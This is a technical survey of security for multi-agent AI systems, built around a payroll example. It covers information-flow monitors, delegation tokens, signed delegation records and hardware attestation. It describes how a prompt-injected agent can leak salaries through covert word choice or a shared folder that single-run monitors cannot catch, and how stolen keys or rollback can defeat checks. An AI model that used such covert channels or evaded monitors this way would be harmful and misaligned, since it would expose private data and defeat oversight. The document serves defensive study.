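Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use nearly the same file-and-network rule as an example of a policy that applies to runs one at a time. The firm's real concern is broader: salaries should have no influence on anything outsiders can see. Security researchers call this noninterference. A simple version says that for any two possible runs t and t′:

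if public inputs(t) = public inputs(t′), then public outputs(t) = public outputs(t′)

Suppose a misled C ends its report with "Done" if the finance director earns more than 150,000 and with "Finished" otherwise. Both words are ordinary. The choice leaks information because C would have written the other word if the salary had been on the other side of 150,000, and a record of a single run doesn't show that. A policy against this leak must therefore apply to a whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a hyperproperty.

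*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can't detect any of these leaks if it looks at only one run and never raises a false alarm, however intelligent it is. Any single run could have come from a system that leaks nothing, for instance one that always ends its reports with "Done", so flagging it could be a false alarm. In the paper's tests, nine language models approved a leaking agent's actions almost every time when they reviewed them one by one, but flagged the leak when they saw two runs side by side.

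Practical monitors instead accept false alarms by enforcing a stricter safety property, which rules out the leak along with some harmless behaviour. For example, the two-state automaton stops C from downloading a library that has nothing to do with salaries. The number of false alarms depends on how coarse the approximation is. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a script which reads one file and then writes another may have copied data between them, and reports false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs in two sets of coding tasks. But tracking copied data doesn't catch the "Done" and "Finished" trick, because C copies nothing. Pandey and colleagues note that a single-run monitor strict enough to catch such hidden influence would reject nearly everything an agent discloses after reading the secret.

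The firm could also compare C's public output when given the real salary file with its output when given an invented one. With ordinary software, a difference would reveal a leak. A language model's output also varies by chance, so the firm would need many runs and would get only statistical evidence. The firm might do better to send out only what C produces from the invented file, since that output can't depend on real salaries.

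### Denning's lattice of labels

To enforce a stricter rule across many files and agents, a monitor has to track what each piece of data might contain. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed attaching labels to data and arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound. This bound, called their join and written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both.

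Suppose the firm protects salary data and customer data. The possible labels are public, {salary}, {customer} and {salary, customer}. The join combines the categories, so {salary} ⊔ {customer} = {salary, customer}. Two rules then govern every flow:

- Anything computed from x and y gets the label L(x) ⊔ L(y).
- Data may go to a destination only if the destination's label is at least as restrictive as the data's.

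Any word a language model produces may depend on anything in its context, so the safe label for C's output is the join of the labels on everything C has read. Once C has opened the salary file, all its later reports count as salary data, even "the tests passed". To send that sentence to A without restricting A, the firm needs a declassification rule, an explicit exception that lets certain information out. The rule weakens the guarantee, and a person has to decide whether the exception is narrow enough.

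The same method can track integrity. The firm can label B's table untrusted, carry that label into whatever C derives from it, and prevent untrusted data from determining where C sends a message. This addresses the confused deputy problem without requiring the model to recognise an injected instruction.

### A leak through a shared folder

Now suppose that the firm sets up a folder for exchanging files with B and grants these permissions:

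| | Salary file | Shared folder | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Read | Write | None |
| B | None | Read | Post |

C reads the salary file and writes a summary to the folder. B reads the summary and posts it to the web. Each agent acts within its own permissions. Giving each agent its own copy of the two-state automaton doesn't help, because C never uses the network and B never opens the salary file.

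This is consistent with Schneider's result that several monitors watching the same system together enforce all of their policies. Both automata enforce their rules correctly, but the two rules together don't imply "salaries never reach the web". Someone has to state that policy for the whole system and give a monitor enough information to check it.

Labels give the monitor the information it needs. When C writes a file to the folder, the file gets the label {salary}. When B reads the file, B's context gets the label too, and the monitor refuses B's post to the public web. In this example, however, B's host would have to apply that last check, and the firm controls only C's side. The firm should therefore fix the folder's label at public and stop C from writing there after C has read the salary file. This also blocks harmless files. To deliver them, C would need a sub-agent that has received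 nothing from C since C read the salary file.

Pandey and colleagues observed a related failure in a working agent. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent made disclosures that were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked each action against the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combined disclosures eliminated the failure. A monitor that records enough of a single run can detect this kind of leak, unlike the hidden influence of a salary on C's wording.

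*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Testing B and C separately therefore can't establish that the payroll system is safe.

### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

The permissions in the table were fixed, but the table grows when agents create other agents and pass permissions to them. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied such systems using an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, changes the matrix by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

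They proved that whether a given right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Subjects represent squares on the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on them, and commands carry out the machine's steps, creating a new subject whenever the tape runs out. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

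The tape is unlimited because new agents and files can always be created. If a harness limits the total number of agents and files, only finitely many matrices are possible, and a program could in principle check them all. Three agents, four files and two rights already give 2²⁴, or about 17 million, matrices. Ten agents and twenty files with the same two rights give 2⁴⁰⁰, far too many to list. Franco and Gershenson reach similar results on whether an agent will ever run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. This question is undecidable in general, and decidable but intractable when memory and running time are limited.

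Undecidability rules out a method that can analyse every system, but a designer can choose a system simple enough to analyse. *SoK* therefore goes too far in concluding from the undecidability of agents' behaviour that nobody can quantify their risk in advance. Enforcement also doesn't require prediction, because a monitor only has to refuse a forbidden step when an agent attempts it. Schneider's paper includes an automaton that enforces rules on an access matrix, including the creation of new principals. A harness can likewise refuse any command that would give B the right to read salaries, without predicting whether such a command will ever come. But the firm can't count on certifying an arbitrary set of delegation rules once and then switching off the check.

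The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder introduced in 1976, restricts the rules enough that an algorithm can decide whether a right can reach a given subject. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y is labeled with the rights x holds over y. If x has a "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds. If x has a "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds. A subject can also create a new node with any rights over it, or remove its own rights. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

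When every node is an active agent willing to cooperate, rights can travel along a chain of take and grant links in either direction. Suppose A has only a grant right over C, which lets A give rights to C but not take them. A can create a new agent D, keep take and grant rights over it, and give C the grant right over D. If a misled C then grants D its right to read the salary file, A can take that right from D. A has gained a right it lacked at the start, even though each agent passed on only rights it held.

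The firm can also use the model to check, before any agent starts, whether B could ever acquire the right to read the salary file. A new agent has links only to its creator, so creating agents never connects two groups that have no take or grant links between them. If B starts in a separate group from every agent that can read the file, it can never acquire that right, however many sub-agents anyone creates. The salaries could still reach B through the shared folder, because that leak requires no transfer of rights.

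## Signed identity and delegation between agents

The take-grant check works because the firm can draw the whole graph of rights. B belongs to another company, so neither side can see the other's part of the graph, and each must rely on the messages it receives. Signatures let each side check some of the claims in those messages.

### What a signature proves about an agent

A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. If agent A receives a tax table with a valid signature, someone with the private key signed exactly that table. To conclude that agent B's company sent it, A's firm needs a reliable record that the public key belongs to that company, and the company must have kept the private key secret.

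Even a valid signature proves little about the agent that signed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why agents are harder to identify than people. Anyone with an agent's files can copy it exactly, including its credentials, and the copies are cryptographically identical. An agent may also respond differently to the same input each time, so its behaviour doesn't identify it. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, which leaves nothing continuous to tie an identity to.

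Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that someone has delegated to it. B's company could replace the model or rewrite B's instructions, and B's signatures would still verify.

An A2A agent card has the same weakness. The company that runs the agent publishes the card at a standard address on its own website and writes every claim on it, including the agent's skills and login requirements. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the model's origin or conduct, so a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes. If B's company writes "tax research from official sources" on its card, a signature shows only that the company made that claim. This is useful if the firm has a contract with the company and can enforce the claim. If A found B by searching the web an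 hour ago, the firm has little more reason to trust the card than it would an advertisement.

### Standards work as of April 2026

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the work of the standards bodies and found that SPIFFE was the most mature option for authentication. SPIFFE is an open standard that gives each running program a short-lived certificate. Before issuing one, its reference software, SPIRE, checks properties of the process, such as its user account and the fingerprint of its container image (the packaged program). Another process on C's machine therefore can't get C's certificate just by asking for it. The payments company Block already used SPIFFE for agents in production. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the infrastructure and not the model running on it.

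AIMS is a draft that builds on SPIFFE. It was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. An agent signs each request with its own key, so someone who steals a token can't use it without that key. Other credentials tie the agent to its human or corporate owner. The IETF had not adopted the draft as a standard, and its security section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

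In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that named five areas to work on, including authentication and protection against prompt injection, but gave no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate initiative on agent standards in the same month.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for a chain of delegations, in which one agent passes authority to a second and the second to a third. The service at the end of the chain had no standard way to trace the authority back to a person. Most of the proposals below try to solve part of this problem.

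### From a person to an agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used protocol that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. For example, a calendar service can read the user's bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who the user is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend these protocols to agents with three tokens:

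- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, sets out what the agent may do. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes (short fingerprints of their contents). It should also give an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

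The references prevent anyone from attaching the employee's delegation to a different agent. A service that trusts the identity provider can check that the caller is an agent, whom it represents and what that person allowed it to do.

Someone still has to write the permission, and South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggest having a language model translate an instruction such as "use the product's code but not the personnel folder" into a formal rule, which the user then reviews. They would base these rules on resources instead of tasks, because a system can list its folders but not everything that counts as updating tax rates. The review is a weak point because, as they warn, people who see frequent requests for approval start granting them without reading.

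These tokens pass the employee's authority to A, which then needs to give C a narrower permission. Prakash (2026) observes in *AIP* that with OAuth only the authorisation server can narrow a permission, so A would have to go back to the server for each sub-agent.

### A token that can only be narrowed

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token for cloud services, called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. It relies on a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

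Suppose the firm's file server has a secret key k and gives A "token 17", which allows reading and writing all of the product's files. The server computes the first signature, s₀. A wants C to work only in the payroll folder and only until 18:00, so A adds two restrictions and computes a new signature for each, using the previous signature as the key:

```
s₀ = HMAC(k,  "token 17")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the payroll folder")
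s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only before 18:00")
```

A gives C the token's name, the two restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. When C asks to change a file, the server starts from k, recomputes all three signatures and compares the last one with C's. If they match, nobody has altered the restrictions, and the server then checks that the request satisfies both.

To remove the time limit or change it to 23:00, C would need s₁, and it can't recover s₁ from s₂. C can use s₂ to add a line of its own, such as "also the personnel folder", and the resulting signature will be correct. But the server treats every line as a further condition. If P is the set of requests that token 17 originally allowed, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets that satisfy each restriction, the server allows

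P ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ …

Adding another restriction can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. C can use the same method to give a sub-agent a read-only token without contacting A or the server.

The cryptography preserves whatever restrictions A chose, including bad ones. A is a language model and might leave the personnel folder accessible by mistake. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with automatic selection of the permissions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang note that this selection may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding the selected permissions.

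Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who holds one can use it. If a misled C copies its token into a report and A forwards the report to B, B can do whatever the token permits. One remedy is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a separate custodian holds them and carries out only the operation that the user approved.

### Chained tokens between companies

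The file server both issues and checks token 17, so it can keep k secret. If B's company had to check the token, it would need k too, and could then forge tokens. Prakash makes this objection to macaroons, but it applies only to the keyed-hash version. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) analyses both that version and a certificate-based one that Birgisson and colleagues had outlined.

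Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) avoids shared secrets by using public-key signatures. For a single step, such as an agent calling a tool, AIP uses a signed token of 356 bytes. For longer chains, it uses the existing Biscuit format, in which each agent appends a signed block. In one of Prakash's examples, a person's system first allows searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents and a 30-minute expiry. The coordinating agent appends a block that allows a specialist only to search, with a budget of 100 cents. The specialist sends the whole chain to the search service, which checks every signature and restriction before it answers. Afterwards, the specialist can append a block with the cost and a hash of the result.

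Prakash describes the narrowing as a cryptographic guarantee. The signatures keep the restrictions intact, but the service still has to evaluate them, and Prakash's threat model assumes it does so honestly. The final block is only the specialist's own account of its work unless someone else checks and signs it.

The budget limit applies to each token separately, and the verifier doesn't add up spending. So an agent with a 500-cent token could give ten sub-agents 500 cents each. Every token would pass, and together they would allow 5,000 cents. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for transactions by people, organisations and agents, handles this by reserving part of a shared limit before it issues a credential.

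AIP adds little delay. Checking a chain of five delegations took 0.745 ms in the Rust version and 0.447 ms in the Python version. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and checking tokens took 2.35 ms on average, out of a total of 2,749 ms.

Prakash also ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They didn't stop agents from exceeding the permitted number of delegations or leaving the reason for a delegation blank, because ordinary tokens have no rules against either. AIP's advantage therefore comes largely from the choice of tests, and an agent can get past the second rule by writing any reason. The results show that the software applies its own rules in these cases, but the tests don't cover an agent that misuses a permission it properly holds, which Prakash places outside the protocol's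 scope.

### Proving that a request meets a private policy

Sometimes the facts that justify a request are confidential. Suppose B's company accepts tasks only from agents with a certain clearance and spending limit, and A's company doesn't want to disclose its agent's. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose attaching such a proof to a specific request.

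In the prototype, the gateway that decides on the request receives the agent's identifier, a hash of the plan, a time and a nonce (a number meant to be used once). The agent's secret, its private attributes and the plan itself stay hidden. The proof is meant to show that the agent knows the secret behind the identifier, that the hidden plan matches the hash, and that the plan and attributes satisfy the policy. Nobody can reuse the proof for a plan with a different hash.

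Producing a proof took 351.9 ms on average over 20 runs, and checking it took 309.4 ms. Both times include program startup, so they aren't comparable with Prakash's figures. An agent that needed a proof for every tool call would still slow down noticeably with this prototype. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also consider using one proof for a whole plan, but that makes it more important that the agent sticks to the plan.

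Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that proof that a request was authorised doesn't show that the software carried out that same request. Showing this takes evidence from the running system. They give only informal arguments for the security of their design and haven't tested it on a chain of delegations.

### Who released the output, and who approved the delegation?

The tokens above help a service decide whether to act. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) look at what investigators need after something goes wrong. If salary data turns up in a report from B, investigators need to know which company released that exact text and whether A's firm gave B the task.

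Liu and Yu have the deployer's software sign each text output, because an agent that held the key could be misled into signing something else. When agent B finishes, that software hashes the text and signs a record containing the hash, the deployer's name, an expiry time, a nonce and a reference to the parent task. The recipient looks up the deployer's public key in a registry, checks the signature and recomputes the hash. If agent A changed even one figure in B's table before passing it on, the recomputed hash would differ from the signed one.

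For the chain of delegations, Liu and Yu compare three designs.

In a signed list, each record contains a hash of its parent's record, and the child's deployer signs the whole. If someone removes a record from the middle or edits an earlier one, a later hash will no longer match.

In a **Merkle chain**, each record contains a single hash, called a Merkle root, that summarises the entire chain so far. This can let someone check one ancestor without receiving the full chain, but the child's deployer is still the only signer.

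In a co-signed graph, when a task passes from one deployer to another, both sign the same statement. The statement contains a hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record except the signatures still to be added.

The difference matters when someone steals the key of B's company. Suppose the thief wants to make it look as though A's firm ordered the release of the salaries:

1. The thief takes a genuine record of A's that is publicly visible and computes its hash.
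2. The thief writes a new record for B that names A's record as its parent.
3. The thief signs the new record with the stolen key.

With the signed list, the hash and signature are both correct, so the verifier accepts the false claim. With the Merkle chain, the thief also recomputes the root, which requires no secret, and the verifier accepts the claim again. The co-signed graph requires a signature from A's deployer on this link. The verifier rejects the claim because any old signature of A's covers a different output hash and nonce, and the thief would have to forge a new one.

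Liu and Yu state this as a theorem. As long as the signature scheme and the hash function are secure, a thief with only the child's key has a negligible chance of success against the co-signed graph. Against the other two designs, the probability is one. Co-signing doesn't help with every theft, however:

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Signed list and Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
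| B's | Name A as the parent of a new record | Accept | Rejects |
| B's | Rewrite later records within B's own company | Accept | Accepts |
| A's | Change A's record after B's refers to it | Reject | Rejects |
| Both | Invent a link between A and B | Accept | Accepts |

The protection also depends on how carefully A's deployer signs. If the deployer's software co-signs any request that has a valid signature from B, a thief can get the missing signature by asking for it. The software has to compare each request with the tasks that A sent. It also has to be online, because the delegation fails without its signature.

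A's deployer can sign the joint statement only after B has produced its output, because the statement includes the hash of that output. The co-signature is therefore evidence for a later investigation and can't be used to authorize B to start work. A permission token such as Prakash's can be used for that, so the two methods complement each other.

### What co-signing costs

Liu and Yu timed only the ancestry checks, using a laptop. The checks averaged 24.3 microseconds for the signed list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. The abstract gives these as times per hop, while the results section gives them as times for checks at a depth of five. Even if each of five hops took 499.2 microseconds, the total would be about 2.5 ms.

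They also ran a complete task on the laptop. A parent agent found a child agent through its A2A card and sent it a job. The child called an MCP tool and wrote its answer with a local Llama 3.1 model. They ran each version 30 times.

| | No evidence | Signed list | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | 813.1 ms |
| Time within which 95% of tasks finished | 846.0 ms | 941.1 ms | 927.7 ms |
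| Size of the evidence | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |
| False claim made with the child's key alone | Nothing to check | Accepted | Rejected |

Co-signing appears to add 42.3 ms, or 5.5%. But the signed list, which involves less work, took longer than the co-signed graph, so part of these differences is probably noise. The direct measurements are more informative. Issuing the co-signed evidence took 11.6 ms and checking it took 16.7 ms, compared with 681.3 ms for the model to write its answer. This test left out the network delays and encrypted connections that real companies would have. In a separate test across three Amazon data-centre zones, issuing took 3.651 ms and checking 5.015 ms on average, again without encryption in transit.

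Liu and Yu presented altered chains to the verifier in 27,000 further trials, and it rejected every one. They treat this as a test of their code, since accepting an altered chain would have meant that the verifier was missing a check.

The security claims assume that the deployer's software signs what it actually released, the registry admits only legitimate deployers, the verifier carries out its checks, and no thief holds both companies' keys. The first assumption is a strong one when the host might be dishonest, and evidence about which code a machine is running can only partly support it.

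Even when all four hold, a harmful output can carry a valid signature. If B repeats the planted request to A, every check will pass. Liu and Yu acknowledge this and don't claim to prevent prompt injection. The signature does give the firm proof that B's company released those words, which helps it decide whose access to withdraw.

### Replay, revocation and open registries

Someone who captures a valid token can try to use it again. Prakash relies mainly on encrypted connections and tokens that expire within an hour, and acknowledges that a replay before expiry can succeed. Liu and Yu's verifier can store the nonces it has received, but another verifier has no access to that list and would accept the same record. Signing each request separately, as in the AIMS draft, makes a captured token useless without the key.

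Even a list of used tokens may not stop a service from paying twice. If two copies of a token arrive at the same moment, the service may look up both before it has marked either as used. It has to check the token and mark it as used in a single step. *Provable Authority* describes credentials that work only once, and cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a similar rule to Google's protocol for payments by agents.

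Withdrawing a permission early is harder. A service can check a macaroon or an AIP chain quickly because it doesn't have to contact anyone, but it also won't learn that the employee has just withdrawn the permission. Under South and colleagues' proposal, it could check at the address in the delegation token, but this would require an extra request and make it dependent on another server. Prakash chose short lifetimes for the first version of AIP and postponed a full revocation system. A thief who stole his 30-minute token could use it for almost half an hour. Liu and Yu's verifier can block a stolen key locally but can't notify others.

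Delegation makes it less obvious which permissions to withdraw. Suppose A and another coordinator have both given C permission to read the product's code, and the firm shuts A down. Cutting off C as well would interrupt the other coordinator's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that follows the graph of delegations and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid.

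All of this assumes that someone controls who gets into the registry. In an open registry, an attacker can enrol under a new name and sign everything correctly. Liu and Yu exclude this case because their verifier couldn't distinguish such an identity from a legitimate deployer's. Ramil and colleagues instead assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. One attacker could then supply most of the votes in a group of agents that decides by majority.

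Ramil and colleagues propose tying each agent to a responsible person, a hash of its model and a record of its usual behaviour. If an operator secretly substitutes another model, the change in behaviour is supposed to reveal it. This is hard to reconcile with Otsuka and colleagues' point that agents vary too much to identify by their behaviour. A large change might show up over many observations, but it won't show up in a single tax table, and a careful substitute could behave normally until it matters. The link to a responsible person looks more useful, though someone has to verify that person, which brings back the gatekeeper that an open registry was meant to avoid.

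A's firm can avoid most of this with B by recording the company's public key when they sign the contract. That doesn't help with an agent that A discovers during a task.

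## Attesting the code an agent runs

A's firm can use a public key recorded in a contract to check that B's company released a tax table, but not to check which program produced it. With remote attestation, a machine's hardware reports which code has been loaded, so A's firm doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

### From a hash to signed evidence

A computer starts in stages. A small built-in program loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the agent's software. For attestation, each stage hashes the next one before running it. This hash, called a measurement, goes into a register, a small store that software can't write to directly. Software can only ask the hardware to replace the old value by this rule, where H is a hash function:

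new = H(old, measurement)

Suppose the measurements of B's bootloader, kernel and agent program are m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register starts at 0 and takes these values:

```
r₁ = H(0,  m₁)    after the bootloader
r₂ = H(r₁, m₂)    after the kernel
r₃ = H(r₂, m₃)    after the agent program
```

If B's company alters the agent program, the kernel computes a different m₃ and the register ends at a different value. The altered program can then add measurements of its own, but finding one that brings the register back to r₃ is infeasible if the hash function is secure.

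The company could also send A's firm the number r₃ without running the program. The hardware therefore signs the register with a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. To stop the company from reusing an old signature, A's firm first sends an unpredictable nonce, and the hardware signs the nonce and the register together. Some TEEs hash a whole packaged program at launch instead of hashing each stage, but they sign the result in the same way.

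*RFC 9334*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues on the architecture of remote attestation, defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. Here B's machine is the attester and A is the relying party. The verifier could be a program at A's firm or an outside service. B can send its evidence to the verifier and show A the signed result, as a traveller shows a passport, or A can forward B's evidence to the verifier, as an employer sends off an applicant's details for a background check. With the first method, B can show the same result to many customers, but it may be out of date by the time A sees it.

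A matching nonce shows only that the hardware signed after A's firm chose the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements may be much older than the signature. If B's program started three weeks ago and an attacker took it over yesterday through a bug, the register still holds r₃.

### What A has to know already

To use the evidence from B's machine, A's firm also needs the hardware maker's public key and the expected hash. The firm uses the key to check the signature and should not get it from B's company. Birkholz and colleagues call the expected hash a reference value.

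What A's firm learns from a matching hash depends on where the expected hash came from. If B's company publishes its source code and a build process that always produces the same file, A's firm can compute the hash itself and read the code behind it. An auditor could also inspect the code privately and publish the hash. If the hash comes only from B's company, a match shows that B runs the program the company named, but not what that program does. The check would still reveal an unannounced substitution, though every legitimate update would also change the hash.

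A's firm also needs to know that the machine that sent the evidence is the one that answered A. Otherwise, B's company could run the expected program on one machine to produce the evidence and have another machine answer A. One solution is for the measured program to include a hash of its reply in the data that the hardware signs.

If all these checks succeed, A learns that a known program in a genuine TEE produced this reply. The TEE also hides the program's memory from the machine's operator, so the firm has some reason to send B confidential data. Birkholz and colleagues list payroll data among the things an owner might release only after such a check.

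### The same hash, different behaviour

Notes from earlier tasks and text from the web enter the model's context after B's program is measured, and either can change what B does. The program's hash is the same whether B reads the tax authority's website or a page that an attacker has planted. B's company could include B's standing instructions and the model itself in the measured package. The hash would then cover them too, but not what B reads.

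*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of trusted execution environments (TEEs) for agents, sorts attackers by how well TEEs stop them. TEEs work best against a dishonest operator who controls the software beneath the agent. They help less against another customer on the same machine, who may learn something from timing or shared memory hardware. They don't stop prompt injection, and a model poisoned during training passes attestation if the verifier expects the poisoned version.

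Forough and colleagues warn that an operator who can't read an agent's memory may still be able to restore the agent to an earlier snapshot. If B had noted that a tax table was out of date, restoring a snapshot from before then would erase the note, and B might send the old table again, with the correct hash. Preventing this requires a separate record of the agent's latest state that the operator can't roll back.

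Suppose B also hands part of its work to a translation agent at a third company. A's firm has checked only B. It can rely on B to check the translator if B's measured code carries out that check and the firm knows which hashes the code accepts. But Forough and colleagues found no general method for combining such evidence along a chain of agents while tracking freshness, withdrawn permissions and the limits of each delegation. Even complete evidence would show only which code ran at each step, not whether the translator's task still matched what the employee asked for.

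### Running the agent inside a TEE

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. An agent's existing software fits more easily into a virtual machine, but the virtual machine's operating system then becomes part of the trusted computing base. None of the three by itself protects data on a graphics processor, where large models usually run. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode for this, which relies on a TEE in the main processor to protect the rest of the system.

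The slowdown can be small. Forough and colleagues cite measurements showing that the H100's protected mode reduced a model's throughput by 4–8%, and that Arm's newer TEE, CCA, added 22% overhead for a model running on a device. Both figures come from models answering prompts, not from agents that call tools and wait for replies.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and called its model, GPT-5.1, through an outside service. On two sets of questions, responses took 25% and 38% longer than without the TEE, largely because of encryption and the extra network steps. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely. In the slower case, the average was 2,828 ms with a standard deviation of 1,663 ms. Producing the signed evidence added about 98 ms, and checking it took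 5 ms.

The TEE also needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much as the small one that can run OpenClaw without a TEE. The difference is about 18 cents an hour, or roughly $130 a month, which would matter to a hobbyist with a free chatbot but hardly to a payroll firm.

### Notarising calls to a model

Many agents send their context to another company's model through an API. The company running such an agent could alter the request or invent the answer. It could use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that it did neither, but *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) describes a way to produce such evidence without one.

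The method adds a notary to the encrypted connection between the agent's host and the API. The host and the notary set up the connection together, and neither can complete it alone, but only the host can read the contents. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange. The host can show a verifier the model's answer without revealing its API password. Each agent has a document that lists the model, the API's address, the notary's key and the hashes of the short programs that convert the agent's text into web requests and back. The verifier checks the exchange against this document.

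A could use the same method to check where the tax table came from. If B notarised its visit to the tax authority's website and revealed the address, A could confirm that the authority's server had sent those rates, which a hash of B's program can't show. But the evidence would cover only the pages B chose to reveal, so A still wouldn't know whether B had also read a planted page.

A dishonest notary could sign an exchange that never took place, so B's company shouldn't run the notary itself. The verifier also has to trust the API provider to run the model it advertises. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent a host from reusing an old proof or choosing which results to show. For example, B's company could request five versions of the table and send A the one it prefers, with a valid proof.

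In tests with five models, the first notarised call took 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd round of a conversation, the range had risen to 1.93 to 7.89 times, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "typically under 3×", but four of the five models exceeded that by round 32. The comparison may somewhat overstate the overhead, since the direct time comes from a single short message and a direct call would also slow down in a long conversation.

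The added delay at round 32 was between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for all five models, even though their direct response times ranged from 0.8 to 4.6 seconds, so it seems to depend on the length of the conversation rather than the model. This is a problem for an agent like B that reads long web pages. The researchers' own notaries handled at most 64 KB in each direction per session, and the public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data. Grigor and colleagues suggest having the agent summarise older parts of the conversation to shorten the requests.

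They also tested an arrangement with less overhead, in which a TEE relays the request to the API and signs a record of it. This added at most 18% to the response time. But the relay handles the unencrypted request, so secrecy again depends on the hardware. In a demonstration with a trading agent, they used the relay for public market prices and the notary for calls to the model.

### Proving each step of the program

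A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly, and the verifier needs no special hardware to check the proof. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs an ordinary program and produces a short proof that the output follows from the program and its inputs. The verifier needs the program's hash but doesn't see the program's private data.

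The system first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's configuration matches a hash registered on a blockchain. After that, it proves each turn of the agent's work. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn.

On a machine with an Apple M1 chip, running the program itself took 9 to 19 ms per stage. Proving took 15 seconds for the face check, 31 seconds for the configuration and 38 to 40 seconds for each of three turns, or about 2 minutes and 40 seconds in total. A verifier could check the final proof, which covers the whole sequence, in 93 ms.

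These times don't include proving the language model's own computation. Lin and colleagues instead verify the encrypted web session through which the model's answer arrived. They don't list the time for this check separately, so its share of the 38 to 40 seconds is unclear. For comparison, Grigor and colleagues report that proving the computation of LeNet-5 takes about 15 seconds per output. That network has only 61,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as modern language models have.

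A proof of correct execution is also useful only if the inputs are genuine. The face check proves that two sets of numbers describing faces are similar, while keeping both private. Someone who controls the machine and has the stored template could submit it in place of the numbers from a new photograph, and the two sets would match perfectly. Preventing this would require separate protection for the camera.

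| Method | What the evidence covers | Whom or what A must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The loaded program, and the model if it runs inside | The hardware maker and whoever can reach the machine | 4–8% less throughput for a model on an H100, 25–38% longer responses for an agent on Amazon's cloud |
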